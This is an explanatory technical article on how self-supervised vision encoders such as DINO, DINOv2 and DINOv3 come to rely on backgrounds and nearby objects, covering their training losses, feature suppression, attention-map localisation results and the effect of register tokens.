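# Background and object bias in self-supervised vision encoders such as DINO and DINOv2

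## How DINO encoders are trained and used

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into vectors of numbers, called features, which other programs use to classify the image, find similar images or outline the objects in it. DINO (2021), DINOv2 (2023) and DINOv3 (2025), all from Meta's research laboratory, are self-supervised, meaning they learn from images without labels or captions. A user can download one, leave its weights unchanged (a "frozen" encoder) and train only a small classifier on its features.

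Classifiers of this kind sometimes rely on the wrong part of the picture. *$A^2$* (Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick, 2026) shows a photograph of a cow beside a man holding a rein. A linear classifier trained on the features of a vision transformer, the type of network behind most DINO encoders, labels the animal a horse. Men with reins usually stand next to horses, and here that association outweighs the animal's appearance. A second classifier, given only crops around the animal's body, labels it a cow.

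The cow is the *target*, the object the label names. The man and the rein are *shortcut features* because they predict the label in the training data but are not part of what the label means. The word "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. *Background bias* is reliance on the scene around the target. *Object bias* is reliance on another object in the image because it is conspicuous or usually accompanies the target. The cow photograph is an example of object bias.

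The standard example of background bias is cattle on grass. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) calls the green pasture behind most photographed oxen a correlated feature, and uses "spurious correlation" only when the pasture leads to a wrong prediction. This distinction is sensible because context is often useful. For example, a blurry brown shape in a field is probably a cow. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) also accept that context informs recognition, and use "typicality bias" only for predictions based on an object's usual context instead of its own appearance. Their term covers much of object bias, but not bias from objects that are merely big or bright and have no usual connection with the target.

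### Patches, tokens and attention

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, or ViT. A ViT cuts an image into small square patches and multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector of fixed length, called a *patch token*. It then adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position, since the order of the patches would otherwise be lost. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches 16 pixels wide, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patch tokens.

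The encoder adds one more vector to these, the *CLS token* (short for "class"), which belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image. It gathers information from all the patches, and its final state usually serves as the summary of the image. The encoder ViT-S/16 (S for small, 16 for the patch width) therefore passes 197 vectors of 384 numbers each through 12 layers.

Tokens exchange information through *attention*. In each layer, learned matrices turn every token into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight with which the CLS token draws on token $i$ depends on how well its query matches that token's key:

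$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q_{\text{CLS}}\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q_{\text{CLS}}\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The weights are positive and add up to 1, and the CLS token receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_i a_i v_i$. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel (six in ViT-S). The weights $a_i$ of one layer form an *attention map* when laid out over the image. Rammohan and colleagues, for instance, average the maps of all heads and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

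The patch tokens attend to one another by the same rule in every layer. After a few layers, the token for a patch on the cow's flank still has that patch's position, but it may also hold information about the man's hand.

### DINO: a student and its moving average

DINO stands for self-distillation with no labels. In ordinary distillation, a student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network that has already been trained. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) instead built the teacher from the student during training.

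Each training step begins with random crops of one image. Two large crops, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, typically cover more than half of it each; several small crops, at 96 by 96 pixels, cover less than half. Random changes of colour and blur make the crops differ further. The student processes all of them and the teacher only the two large ones. In both networks a small extra module, the projection head, turns the CLS token into $K$ scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

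$$P_s(x)^{(i)} = \frac{\exp(g_s(x)^{(i)}/\tau_s)}{\sum_{k}\exp(g_s(x)^{(k)}/\tau_s)}$$

The temperature $\tau_s$ controls how peaked the distribution is. The $K$ outputs work like categories that are learned during training rather than defined in advance. Users discard the projection head after training.

The student must now match, from each of its crops, the distribution that the teacher computed from a different crop. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy $H(a,b) = -\sum_k a^{(k)}\log b^{(k)}$, and the full loss adds it up over all pairs:

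$$L(\theta_s)=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\ \sum_{v\in V\setminus\{u_i\}} H\big(P_t(u_i),\,P_s(v)\big)$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two large crops, $V\setminus\{u_i\}$ is the set of all crops except $u_i$, and $\theta_s$ stands for the student's weights. Suppose there were only three categories, and the teacher gave them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while the student gave 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The cross-entropy would be about 0.89. If the student matched the teacher exactly, it would fall to about 0.80, the minimum for this teacher output. To lower the loss, the student therefore has to give a small crop of an ear roughly the same output that the teacher gives for most of the animal. But the loss falls when the outputs for two crops agree, whatever the crops have in common, and it gives a crop of bare grass the same weight as a crop of the ear. *Augmentation Strategy for DINO in Glaucoma Classification*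 (2026) makes the point about agreement for photographs of the retina.

Only the student learns by gradient descent. After each step, the teacher's weights $\theta_t$ move towards the student's weights $\theta_s$ by the rule $\theta_t \leftarrow \lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$. During training, $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 to 1, so the teacher initially covers 0.4% of the distance per step. This makes the teacher an average of many past students, and Caron and colleagues found that it outperformed the current student throughout training. When they used a plain copy of the student as the teacher, accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, was 0.1%, compared with 72.8% with the moving average.

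If the teacher and student gave the same output for every image, they would always agree, but their features would be worthless. This failure, called collapse, happens when either one category dominates for every image or all categories come out equally likely. *Centring* subtracts a running mean of the teacher's scores before the softmax, which stops any single category from dominating but pushes the output towards uniformity. *Sharpening* has the opposite effect by giving the teacher a lower temperature (0.04 to 0.07) than the student (0.1). Training avoided collapse only when both operations were used.

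### What DINOv2 and DINOv3 add

DINO learned from ImageNet without its labels, and its loss acted on the CLS token only. Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023), in *DINOv2*, kept that loss and added one for the patches, taken from an earlier method called iBOT. It hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and the student has to predict, at each hidden position, the distribution that the teacher computes there:

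$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{iBOT}} = -\sum_i p_{ti}\log p_{si}$$

The sum runs over the hidden patches $i$. The student can use only what surrounds a hidden patch to fill it in, so this loss trains patch tokens to draw on their neighbourhood. Removing the loss lowered the score on a segmentation benchmark from 47.1 to 44.2, but lowered ImageNet classification accuracy by only half a point. Another term, KoLeo, spreads the features of a batch apart, which mainly helps image retrieval.

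The DINOv2 team also changed the training data. They started with 1.2 billion unique web images and kept those that resembled images in existing curated collections, including ImageNet and a set of landmark photographs. The team measured resemblance with an encoder, so they needed no captions or tags. The resulting dataset, LVD-142M, has 142 million images. In a shorter comparison run, an encoder trained on this dataset scored 73.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, while one trained on the same number of unselected web images scored 59.4%. The largest DINOv2 encoder has 1.1 billion parameters, and the team distilled the smaller ones from it.

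Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters. They used clustering to select 1.689 billion images from about 17 billion in public Instagram posts, then added ImageNet and other collections. At this scale, classification with the CLS token improved throughout training, but segmentation with the patch tokens got worse after about 200,000 steps. Patch tokens became more similar to the CLS token and to tokens from irrelevant patches elsewhere in the image, so each held less information about its own location and more about the whole image.

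Their remedy, *Gram anchoring*, holds the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier and better state of the network. If the rows of $X_S$ are the student's patch features, scaled to length 1, then $X_S X_S^\top$ lists the similarity of every patch to every other. $X_G$ holds the same features from the earlier network, and the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \left\lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \right\rVert_F^2$$

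Gram anchoring repairs the spatial detail of the features. It lets the features change as long as the pattern of similarities between them stays the same. The team turned on this loss only after a million training steps, and segmentation improved within the next 10,000. The formula has no term that distinguishes a target from its background.

DINO-DETR, Co-DINO and Grounding DINO share the DINO name and little else with these encoders. They are object detectors, which learn from annotated examples to draw boxes around objects. Gairola and colleagues test Co-DINO and Grounding DINO alongside DINOv2 and DINOv3 but list them in separate families, and a result for Co-DINO is not evidence about a DINO encoder.

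### Ways of using the features

The simplest way to use a DINO encoder requires no further training. A *nearest-neighbour* classifier stores the features of labelled images, finds those closest to a new image's features (20 in the DINO experiments) and predicts the new image's label by a vote among their labels. Image retrieval works the same way without the vote. Both methods rely on the similarity between feature vectors, whether it comes from the object or the background.

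A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on the features of a frozen encoder. For a feature vector $f$, it computes a score $w_c\cdot f + b_c$ for each class $c$ and picks the class with the highest score. Training changes only $w_c$ and $b_c$, so the features stay fixed, but the probe can give some directions in them a large weight and others little or none. *Fine-tuning* also updates the encoder, which changes the features, so a finding about frozen features may not hold afterwards.

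On ImageNet, Caron and colleagues report 74.5% accuracy for the small DINO encoder with nearest neighbours, 77.0% with a linear probe and 81.5% after fine-tuning. Oquab and colleagues report 83.5%, 86.5% and 88.5% for the largest DINOv2 encoder. They call fine-tuning optional because it adds only two points over the probe. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of ultrasound images, still uses both probing and fine-tuning to assess four of the smaller DINOv3 encoders, which it includes as general-purpose baselines.

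A fourth use of DINO encoders is to turn their attention maps into rough object masks. The DINO paper kept the patches that together received 60% of the CLS token's attention in the last layer and compared this region with outlines drawn by people. It scored the match with the Jaccard index, which is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. DINO's ViT-S/16 scored 45.9 out of 100, compared with 27.3 for the same architecture trained with labels and 22.0 for an untrained one. This is remarkable for a network trained without outlines, but it is still far from a clean mask. The score also doesn't measure whether the map would select the cow or the man in an image that contains both but is labeled only "cow".

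### Attention, content and use

Where an encoder attends, what its features contain, and what a classifier trained on those features uses are three separate things. An attention map that highlights an animal therefore does not prove that the animal will be classified by its own visual traits.

Where the CLS token attends does not determine what information it contains, because of the mixing described above. Even if it attended only to patches of the cow in the last layer, those patch tokens could have picked up information about the man, the rein and the field in earlier layers. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) therefore distinguishes late masking, which removes regions from the finished features, from early masking, which sets all attention to and from the removed patches to zero in every layer of the network that makes the prediction.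 Only early masking guarantees that no information from the removed patches reaches the remaining ones. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) found that models without such a hard early mask could predict an attribute from the features inside a mask that covered only part of the relevant region, because those features already contained information from the rest of it.

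Even if an encoder's features contain information about the background, a classifier trained on them may not use it. If swapping a meadow for a beach shifts the feature vector by $u$, the score of class $c$ changes by $w_c\cdot u$, which may be large or zero depending on the probe's learned weights. *Representational Difference Explanations* (2025) compared how DINO and DINOv2 group photographs of primates. DINO had separate groups for siamangs on grass and for various primates behind fencing, while DINOv2 grouped siamangs from a variety of surroundings together. This is good evidence that the setting affects DINO's features, and weaker evidence that it affects DINOv2's less, but it does not show that a species classifier trained on DINO's features would rely on cues such as fencing.

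The inference also fails in the other direction, because a classifier may rely on the background even when the encoder's features describe the target well. The Waterbirds test set consists of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes. It is usually scored by *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the classifier does worst. Rammohan and colleagues measured 72.7% for an ordinary linear probe on the small DINOv2 encoder. Retraining only the last layer, on data that represented all combinations equally, gave 90.4%. The features therefore already contained information about the bird that the ordinary probe had not fully used.

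## Why training without labels can store backgrounds and nearby objects

Two crops of the same photograph usually share a scene. One may show a cow's head and the other its hind legs, but both are likely to include some of the same meadow. Features that describe the meadow therefore help match the two crops and lower DINO's loss, as do features that describe the cow, and no term in the loss favours one kind of feature over the other.

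### What a crop of grass has to predict

Some small crops contain no part of the animal. The student's target for such a crop is still the teacher's output for a large crop, which probably shows most of the cow. Let $c$ be the small crop and $x$ the large one. Many training photographs could have produced a crop that looks like $c$, so the expected loss for $c$ is an average over all of them:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[H(P_t(x),P_s(c))\mid c\big] = -\sum_k \bar P_t^{(k)}(c)\,\log P_s^{(k)}(c),\qquad \bar P_t(c)=\mathbb{E}\big[P_t(x)\mid c\big]$$

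The right-hand side is the cross-entropy between the averaged teacher output and the student's output. It is lowest when the two match, so the best student output for $c$ is $\bar P_t(c)$. This is the average teacher output over all images that could have produced the crop, weighted by how likely each was to produce it.

As an invented example, suppose 100 photographs yield nearly identical crops of grass, and 70 of them show cows and 30 show sheep. The teacher's output covers two categories and is (0.9, 0.1) for the cow pictures and (0.1, 0.9) for the sheep pictures. The teacher's average output for the first category is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, so the best student output for bare grass is (0.66, 0.34), with a mean loss of 0.64. The mean loss would be 0.69 for an output of (0.5, 0.5) and 0.85 for (0.9, 0.1). After training, a crop of empty grass therefore produces an output that leans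 towards cows.

Encoding grass helps the student only because grass appears with a different mixture of animals than a beach or a road does. If cows and sheep appeared in a 70 to 30 ratio in front of every background, the best output would be the same for every crop without an animal, and the student would not need to encode the grass.

DINO also learns its categories during training, and these may come to represent the scene. Suppose the teacher gave all 100 photographs a probability of 0.9 for a single "meadow" category. A crop of grass could then match its target exactly, and its loss would fall from 0.64 to 0.33. But crops that show only an ear would have a higher loss, since an ear does not reveal whether the cow is in a field or a barn. Whether scene or animal categories give the lower total loss depends on how many crops show each.

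The derivation treats the teacher as fixed, although the teacher changes with the student, and it assumes that the network can produce any output for any crop. It also describes only the output of the projection head, which users discard. If the outputs for grass and sand differ, the features fed into the head must differ too, but those features may also contain much other information.

Meehan, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?*, measured how much a background crop reveals about the missing object. They trained two models on separate parts of ImageNet. From each test photograph they cut the largest crop that did not touch the box around the labelled object, then found the crop's 100 nearest neighbours in a third set of images and took a majority vote of their labels. With VICReg, another self-supervised method that matches crops, the vote gave the correct label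 far more often than the chance rate of 1 in 1,000, even when the model had never seen the photograph. Meehan and colleagues call this association *correlation* and define it by the same kind of conditional probability as the 70% chance of a cow given grass.

The model that had trained on the photograph did considerably better, which means it had also memorised particular pairings of background and object. For one crop of plain water, this model's neighbours were all pictures of dams, which was correct, while the other model's included sea turtles and submarines. The team estimated that VICReg had memorised at least 10% of its training images in this way. DINO memorised less than VICReg but more than a network trained with labels.

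However, memorisation is a weak explanation for background bias in the released encoders. Meehan and colleagues mostly tested convolutional networks and mostly measured the output of the projection head. Memorisation almost disappeared in VICReg's encoder, the part that users keep, though not in SimCLR's. *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (2025) found that open-source models memorise significantly less than similar models trained on a smaller subset of the data. But a model trained on a larger collection still learns to associate cows with grass if the cows in it usually stand on grass.

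DINOv2's masked-patch loss works the same way at single positions. The best student output at a hidden patch is the average of the teacher's outputs there over all images that fit the visible patches. If the mask covers part of a cow's flank, the visible legs and back largely determine what is missing. If it covers the whole cow, only the grass is visible, and the best output reflects whatever usually stands in a field. Similarly, if a hand and rein are visible, the best output would reflect a horse behind the mask. This loss can therefore build associations between neighbouring things directly into the patch tokens, which the CLS loss trains only indirectly. It also helps with small objects, because each has its own targets at its own positions and does not have to share a single summary vector with the rest of the image.

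### Easy features can suppress others

Storing the background would do little harm if the features described the target equally well. Research on *feature suppression* has examined whether an easily learned feature can keep another one from being learned at all. Most of this work concerns contrastive learning, a family of methods that compares each image with others. The encoder $f$ has to give two crops of one image, $x$ and $x^+$, similar features, and crops $x_i^-$ of other images dissimilar ones. The usual loss is called InfoNCE:

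$$-\log\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^+)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{f(x)\cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}$$

Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80 pixels. They trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on these images, then tested its features with a linear probe on one digit at a time. When both digits were small during training, the probe recognised the small digit 98.7% of the time. When the other digit was 80 pixels wide, accuracy on the small one fell to 20.3%, not far above the 16.5% of an untrained network. The same architecture trained with labels reached 99.0%. With a lower temperature $\tau$, SimCLR's accuracy still fell to 39.9%.

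Accuracy on the small digit fell when it had a much larger neighbour. The number of objects was not the cause, because accuracy stayed near 99% when the training canvas held eight digits of equal size. This makes the experiment the closest laboratory model of bias towards conspicuous objects.

Chen and colleagues also added random bits to each image as extra colour channels, identical in both crops. The bits were unrelated to the picture, but a handful of them stopped the encoder from learning the digits, and they also harmed learning on photographs. Like these bits, a background is easy to detect and appears in both crops. But two crops of a meadow differ, and a meadow is harder to detect than a bit, so the experiment probably exaggerates the effect of a real background.

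Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) formalised the problem in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* They define an encoder as suppressing a feature if the distribution of its outputs stays the same whatever value the feature takes, and as distinguishing the feature if different values lead to outputs that never overlap. They assumed independent, uniformly distributed features and an unlimited number of comparison images, and proved that both kinds of encoder can reach the minimum of the InfoNCE loss, so better optimisation does not rule out suppression.

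They then trained 33 encoders on synthetic images that varied in colour, shape and texture. Encoders with a lower loss tended to make fewer errors on colour and more on shape and texture. Making the comparisons harder, by lowering the temperature or using comparison images that were more alike, reduced errors on shape and texture but increased them on colour. A developer who watches only the training loss could therefore see it improve while the features needed for a particular task get worse.

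It is unclear how far these results apply to DINO, which does not compare an image with others. Robinson and colleagues left other self-supervised methods for future work. Chen and colleagues ran a preliminary test of random bits on BYOL, which, like DINO, trains a student against a moving average of itself, and found suppression there too. They expected clustering-based methods to show the same effect but did not test them.

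A simple case suggests that DINO's loss allows suppression as well. Every crop shows both a scene and an animal, and there are $K$ scenes and $K$ animals, all equally frequent and occurring in every combination. An encoder that assigns each scene its own category with near certainty has a loss close to zero, and because it uses all categories equally, centring does not penalise it. An encoder that does the same with animals has an equally low loss. Nothing in training favours the animal encoder, although only its output identifies animals.

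This concerns only the output of the head, and the features may keep both kinds of information. For example, the Waterbirds result for the small DINOv2 encoder shows that training had not removed information about the birds from its features. Suppression seems possible in self-distillation, but the drop from 98.7% to 20.3% does not show how large the effect would be there. The problem also persisted after the early contrastive methods. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024), which credits Chen and colleagues with first observing suppression, reports that few methods specifically address it and connects it with CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions.

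### Photographs with one central object

Matching crops of the same photograph can push the features of different objects together, although an encoder needs to keep them apart to recognise the objects. *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Purushwalkam and Gupta, 2020) gives the example of a living area, where one crop shows the couch and others show the dining table, the refrigerator or a window. The paper proposes that encoders trained this way still learn to recognise objects because a typical ImageNet photograph has a single object in the middle, so most crops contain part of it.

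To test this, they trained the contrastive method MoCo v2 on 118,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and separately on 118,000 crops of single objects from COCO. They then trained classifiers on the features for Pascal VOC, another set of labelled scenes. On whole Pascal photographs, the encoder trained on scenes scored 64.4 (mean average precision, out of 100) and the one trained on crops scored 59.6. On crops of single objects from the Pascal photographs, the encoder trained on crops scored higher, at 75.3 compared with 71.9.

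The encoder trained on scenes did better when the test kept the surroundings and worse when it removed them. The boxes contain fewer pixels and less variety than the scenes, which may explain why the encoder trained on boxes did worse in the first case, but not why it did better in the second. It may have done better there because cut-out objects look more like its training images. Purushwalkam and Gupta therefore also compared the encoders on whole photographs that contained a table or a chair but not both. The encoder trained on boxes scored higher again, but only by 74.9 to 73.6.

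These experiments used a contrastive loss, but the argument applies directly to DINO because it also matches crops of one image. Hızlı, Yıldız and Marttinen (2025) apply the same argument to self-distillation in *Object-level Self-Distillation for Vision Pretraining*. They note that roughly 20% of ImageNet images need more than one label. In their example, a photograph labelled "ox" also contains a barn, and the teacher may receive a crop of one while the student receives a crop of the other. The loss then pulls the outputs for ox and barn together, and the CLS token mixes the two.

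Central objects reduce the problem of empty crops, but Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2023) conclude in *DenseDINO* that training pushes the encoder to represent the most salient object and neglect small ones. They reason that a crop is more likely to contain a large object than a small one, so the large object tends to appear in both the teacher's crop and the student's. A small object often appears in the teacher's crop but not in the student's, and information about it then does not help the two outputs agree.

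One experiment varied crop size in DINO itself, using a very small vision transformer trained for 100 epochs. Each image supplied the two usual large crops and four extra crops at 96 by 96 pixels. When the extra crops each covered 5–40% of the image, ImageNet accuracy was 58.8% and the segmentation score was 39.7. When they each covered 40–100%, accuracy fell to 56.1% and the segmentation score rose to 42.6. This fits the explanation, since the most salient object in an ImageNet photograph is usually the labelled one, whereas segmentation requires all the objects. But the experiment did not vary object size, and small crops could also harm segmentation for other reasons, such as making the encoder represent position less precisely.

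The salient object is not always the labelled one, even in ImageNet. Meehan and colleagues mention the tench, a fish that often appears in an angler's hands. The angler usually takes up more of the picture than the fish, so crop matching would favour features of the angler.

The same preference probably extends to DINOv2, since ImageNet was one of the collections used to choose its training images. The landmark photographs are a partial exception, because their subject is the building or the view. Since Oquab and colleagues compared whole images, a photograph could be selected for its scene as well as its object. A search that starts from a cow on grass is likely to return more cows on grass, which would preserve the uneven mix of backgrounds that makes grass predictive.

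### Whether context is an error

Context carries real information about what is in a picture, which is a good argument against calling any of this a defect. In the déjà vu experiments, Meehan and colleagues looked at the ten background crops from which both models most confidently identified a yellow garden spider. Seven clearly showed the zigzag band that these spiders weave into their webs. A biologist would use the same clue, and one studying webs would want it in the features even if no spider were visible.

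Purushwalkam and Gupta's definition of an ideal representation makes the point precise. Let $Y(x)$ be the label of image $x$ in some task, and $t$ a change to the image. An ideal representation $h^*$ satisfies

$$Y(t(x)) = Y(x)\ \Rightarrow\ h^*(t(x)) = h^*(x)$$

Suppose $t$ replaces a meadow with a beach. The species label stays the same, so the ideal features for naming the species must not change. Those features would be useless for naming the habitat, which does change, so no encoder can be ideal for both tasks. DINO's training never specifies $Y$, so whether the grass is spurious or relevant depends on the task someone later chooses.

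I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but training without labels is not neutral about what matters.

The people who design the random changes to the crops partly decide which features training treats as incidental. DINO alters colours at random, which makes colour a poor way to match two crops. Chen and colleagues note that without such changes, learning the distribution of colours suppresses learning the class of the object. Cropping, recolouring and blurring all leave the scene recognisable, so the recipe in effect treats colour as incidental and the background as content. Replacing backgrounds during training would treat scenes as incidental too, which would make the encoder less useful for classifying habitats.

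The argument from missing tasks also justifies only the storage of context, not the loss of other information. A user can train a classifier for either the bird or the water behind it if the features hold information about both, but no classifier on the frozen features can recover the bird if training has suppressed it.

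## What the attention maps select

If training an encoder to match crops favours the most conspicuous thing in a photograph, the CLS token should give most of its attention to the patches that show it. In many photographs, that thing is also the labelled object. Rammohan and colleagues measured how closely attention coincides with the labelled object by comparing the attention maps of more than 20 encoders with boxes around the labelled objects in 5,794 Waterbirds images and 50,000 ImageNet images.

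### Two measures of localisation

Each attention head $h$ has weights $a^h$, the softmax of the scaled dot products between the CLS token's query and all the keys. Rammohan and colleagues averaged these weights over the $H$ heads of the last layer to get $a=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}a^h$.

If $P$ is the set of all patches and $B$ the set of patches inside the box, the *share of attention in the box* is

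$$M=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}a_i}{\sum_{i\in P}a_i}$$

The *hit rate* is the proportion of images in which the peak of the map lies inside the box. The two measures can give different results. Suppose ten patches on a bird receive 6% of the attention each, one patch of sky receives 10%, and the other patches split the remaining 30%. The share in the box is 60%, but the peak is on the sky.

The denominator of $M$ includes only attention to patches, so $M$ excludes any weight from the CLS token to itself or to other tokens that carry no image patch. In the largest DINOv2 encoder, the excluded weight is more than half of the total.

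### Smaller encoders attend more to the target

The results in the table are percentages. The DINOv2 encoders in the table have *register tokens*, extra tokens that don't represent image patches and that the network can use for internal computation. DeiT-S is a vision transformer trained with labels.

| Encoder | Parameters | Waterbirds, share in box | Waterbirds, hit rate | ImageNet, share in box | ImageNet, hit rate |
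|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 21M | 68.9 | 93.9 | 68.1 | 84.9 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 86M | 64.9 | 93.4 | 65.9 | 82.9 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 21M | 82.0 | 94.7 | 74.5 | 83.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 86M | 76.4 | 87.5 | 72.6 | 81.8 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 300M | 65.0 | 82.3 | 67.8 | 76.7 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G | 1.1B | 60.8 | 81.9 | 67.6 | 76.5 |
| DINOv3 ViT-S/16 | 21M | 76.7 | 91.3 | 72.3 | 82.1 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 86M | 73.5 | 87.7 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
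| DINOv3 ViT-L/16 | 300M | 69.0 | 88.8 | 70.5 | 82.4 |
| DINOv3 ViT-7B/16 | 6.7B | 57.7 | 79.8 | 64.9 | 75.6 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 21M | 39.4 | 15.7 | 44.2 | 30.1 |

The largest encoder in each DINO family put less attention on the target here than the smallest did, although larger encoders usually classify better. Rammohan and colleagues call this inverse scaling. They also found it in iBOT and in MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. The decline is not always steady; on ImageNet, for example, the DINOv3 encoder with the most attention on the target is ViT-B.

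These encoders also differ in training and patch size. Oquab and colleagues distilled the smaller DINOv2 encoders from the largest one, so the 21-point drop on Waterbirds may partly reflect how each was trained. Caron and colleagues trained both sizes of the original DINO without a larger teacher, and the drop there is only 4 points. But iBOT, which is also self-distilled, lost 14 points between ViT-S and ViT-L, so distillation from a larger encoder probably doesn't explain the whole trend. Patch size matters too, as the small DINO encoder scored 75.7% on Waterbirds with patches 8 pixels wide and 68.9% with patches 16 pixels wide.

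The comparison between DINO ViT-S/16 and DeiT-S/16 is cleaner because they share an architecture, patch size and training set but differ in training objective. DeiT-S put 39.4% of its attention in the box, and its attention peaked there in only 15.7% of Waterbirds images. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) found a likely reason in somewhat larger transformers. In the middle and late layers of those trained with labels or captions, the attention maps become sparse patterns of bright points that repeat across heads and have no apparent connection with the objects. The paper suggests that these layers compute the final answer and no longer process the scene. Feature quality keeps improving in the same layers, so poor maps do not imply poor features.

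Among encoders trained on images and captions, the hit rate showed no consistent trend with model size. Four OpenCLIP encoders, from smallest to largest, had hit rates of 16.6%, 81.5%, 43.1% and 58.5% on Waterbirds. Rammohan and colleagues compared two encoders with the same architecture and objective but different training data, and found hit rates of 81.5% and 17.2%. The inverse scaling finding therefore concerns self-supervised encoders, and training data could affect their hit rates too.

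Rammohan and colleagues also considered whether averaging over heads could explain the trend, since ViT-G has 24 heads and ViT-S has six, and an average of more heads tends to be more diffuse. To test this, they kept only ViT-G's six most concentrated heads and used the resulting map on Spawrious, a benchmark of dog breeds in misleading locations. The top tenth of patches now received 72% of the attention instead of 50%, but a classifier trained on crops chosen with the map became slightly less accurate. According to Rammohan and colleagues, the attention was concentrating on objects other than the main one.

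### What a box cannot show

A map that gave every patch the same weight would still get a score equal to the box's share of the image, so the 44.2% that DeiT-S scores on ImageNet is hard to interpret on its own. Comparisons between encoders are safer because all of them are scored on the same boxes.

The position of the target also matters. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and when Walmer and colleagues averaged DINO's attention maps over 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the result was a blob in the centre. The birds in Waterbirds also tend to be near the middle, so a fixed map that was always brightest there would score well without responding to the bird. However, there is good evidence that DINOv2's attention does more than favour the centre. On the 58 test images with the bird furthest from the centre, a classifier using crops chosen by attention was right 91.4% of the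 time, compared with 84.5% for one that always used the centre.

A box also usually includes some background in its corners. If a man stands in front of a cow, attention to his hand counts as attention to the cow whenever the hand falls inside the cow's box. Attention outside the box is ambiguous too. $M$ is the same whether the remaining attention is spread over a meadow, which would suggest background bias, or concentrated on a tractor, which would suggest object bias. To tell the two apart, a study would need outlines of every object in the picture.

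### High-norm tokens in the background

In large vision transformers, bright spots in the background of an attention map often come from a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors (high norms), rather than from the encoder relying on the background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced the spots to these tokens in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) reports that every token norm in the original DINO is below 100, while some in DINOv2 exceed 150. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that high-norm tokens make up about 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens.

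These tokens tend to appear where a patch looks much like its neighbours, as in a clear sky. The network can overwrite such a patch with little loss because the surrounding patches hold nearly the same information. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses these tokens for internal computation. Their evidence was that the tokens were worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but better for tasks that depend on the whole image.

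A bright spot on the sky above a cow may therefore mark a token that holds information about either the cow or the meadow, and the map cannot show which.

The CLS token receives $a_i v_i$ from each token, so a token's contribution depends on its value $v_i$ as well as its weight $a_i$. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that in OpenCLIP, computing the values already suppresses noise from the background. A background token may thus have a large weight and still contribute little.

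### What registers repaired

Darcet and colleagues added register tokens so that the network could do this work outside the patch tokens. The registers enter alongside the CLS and patch tokens and take part in attention like any other token. In a DINOv2 model trained with four registers, the unusually high norms appeared only in the registers and no longer in any patch token. The attention maps became smoother, and the patch features gave better results on tasks such as segmentation.

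Registers greatly change where attention peaks. In the large DINOv2 encoders without registers, Rammohan and colleagues found that the last layer's attention peaked outside the target's box in more than 80% of images. With registers, ViT-G's attention peaked inside the box in 81.9% of Waterbirds images. The gap between ViT-S and ViT-G in the share of attention also narrowed, from 37 points to 21 on Waterbirds and from 25 to 7 on ImageNet, while ViT-S's share changed by less than 2.5 points.

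Interpreting a DINOv2 attention map requires knowing which version of the encoder produced it, because Meta released these encoders both with and without registers. This is also true of the popular ViT-B, whose hit rate without registers fell sharply at layer 9 of 12.

Even with registers, the larger encoders localised worse. Rammohan and colleagues measured the share of attention in the box at each layer. In ViT-S and ViT-B, this share was highest in the last layer, but it peaked at layer 21 of 24 in ViT-L and at layer 32 of 40 in ViT-G. Between those peaks and the last layer, it fell by 12 to 13 points on Waterbirds and by 4 to 6 points on ImageNet.

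Over the same layers, the CLS token's attention shifted from the patches to the registers. In ViT-G on Waterbirds, the registers' share of total attention rose from 41% at layer 32 to 55% at the last layer, while the patches' share fell from 57% to 40%. The reported 60.8% in the bird's box is a share of that 40%, so only about 24% of the CLS token's total attention fell on the box at the last layer, down from about 42% at layer 32.

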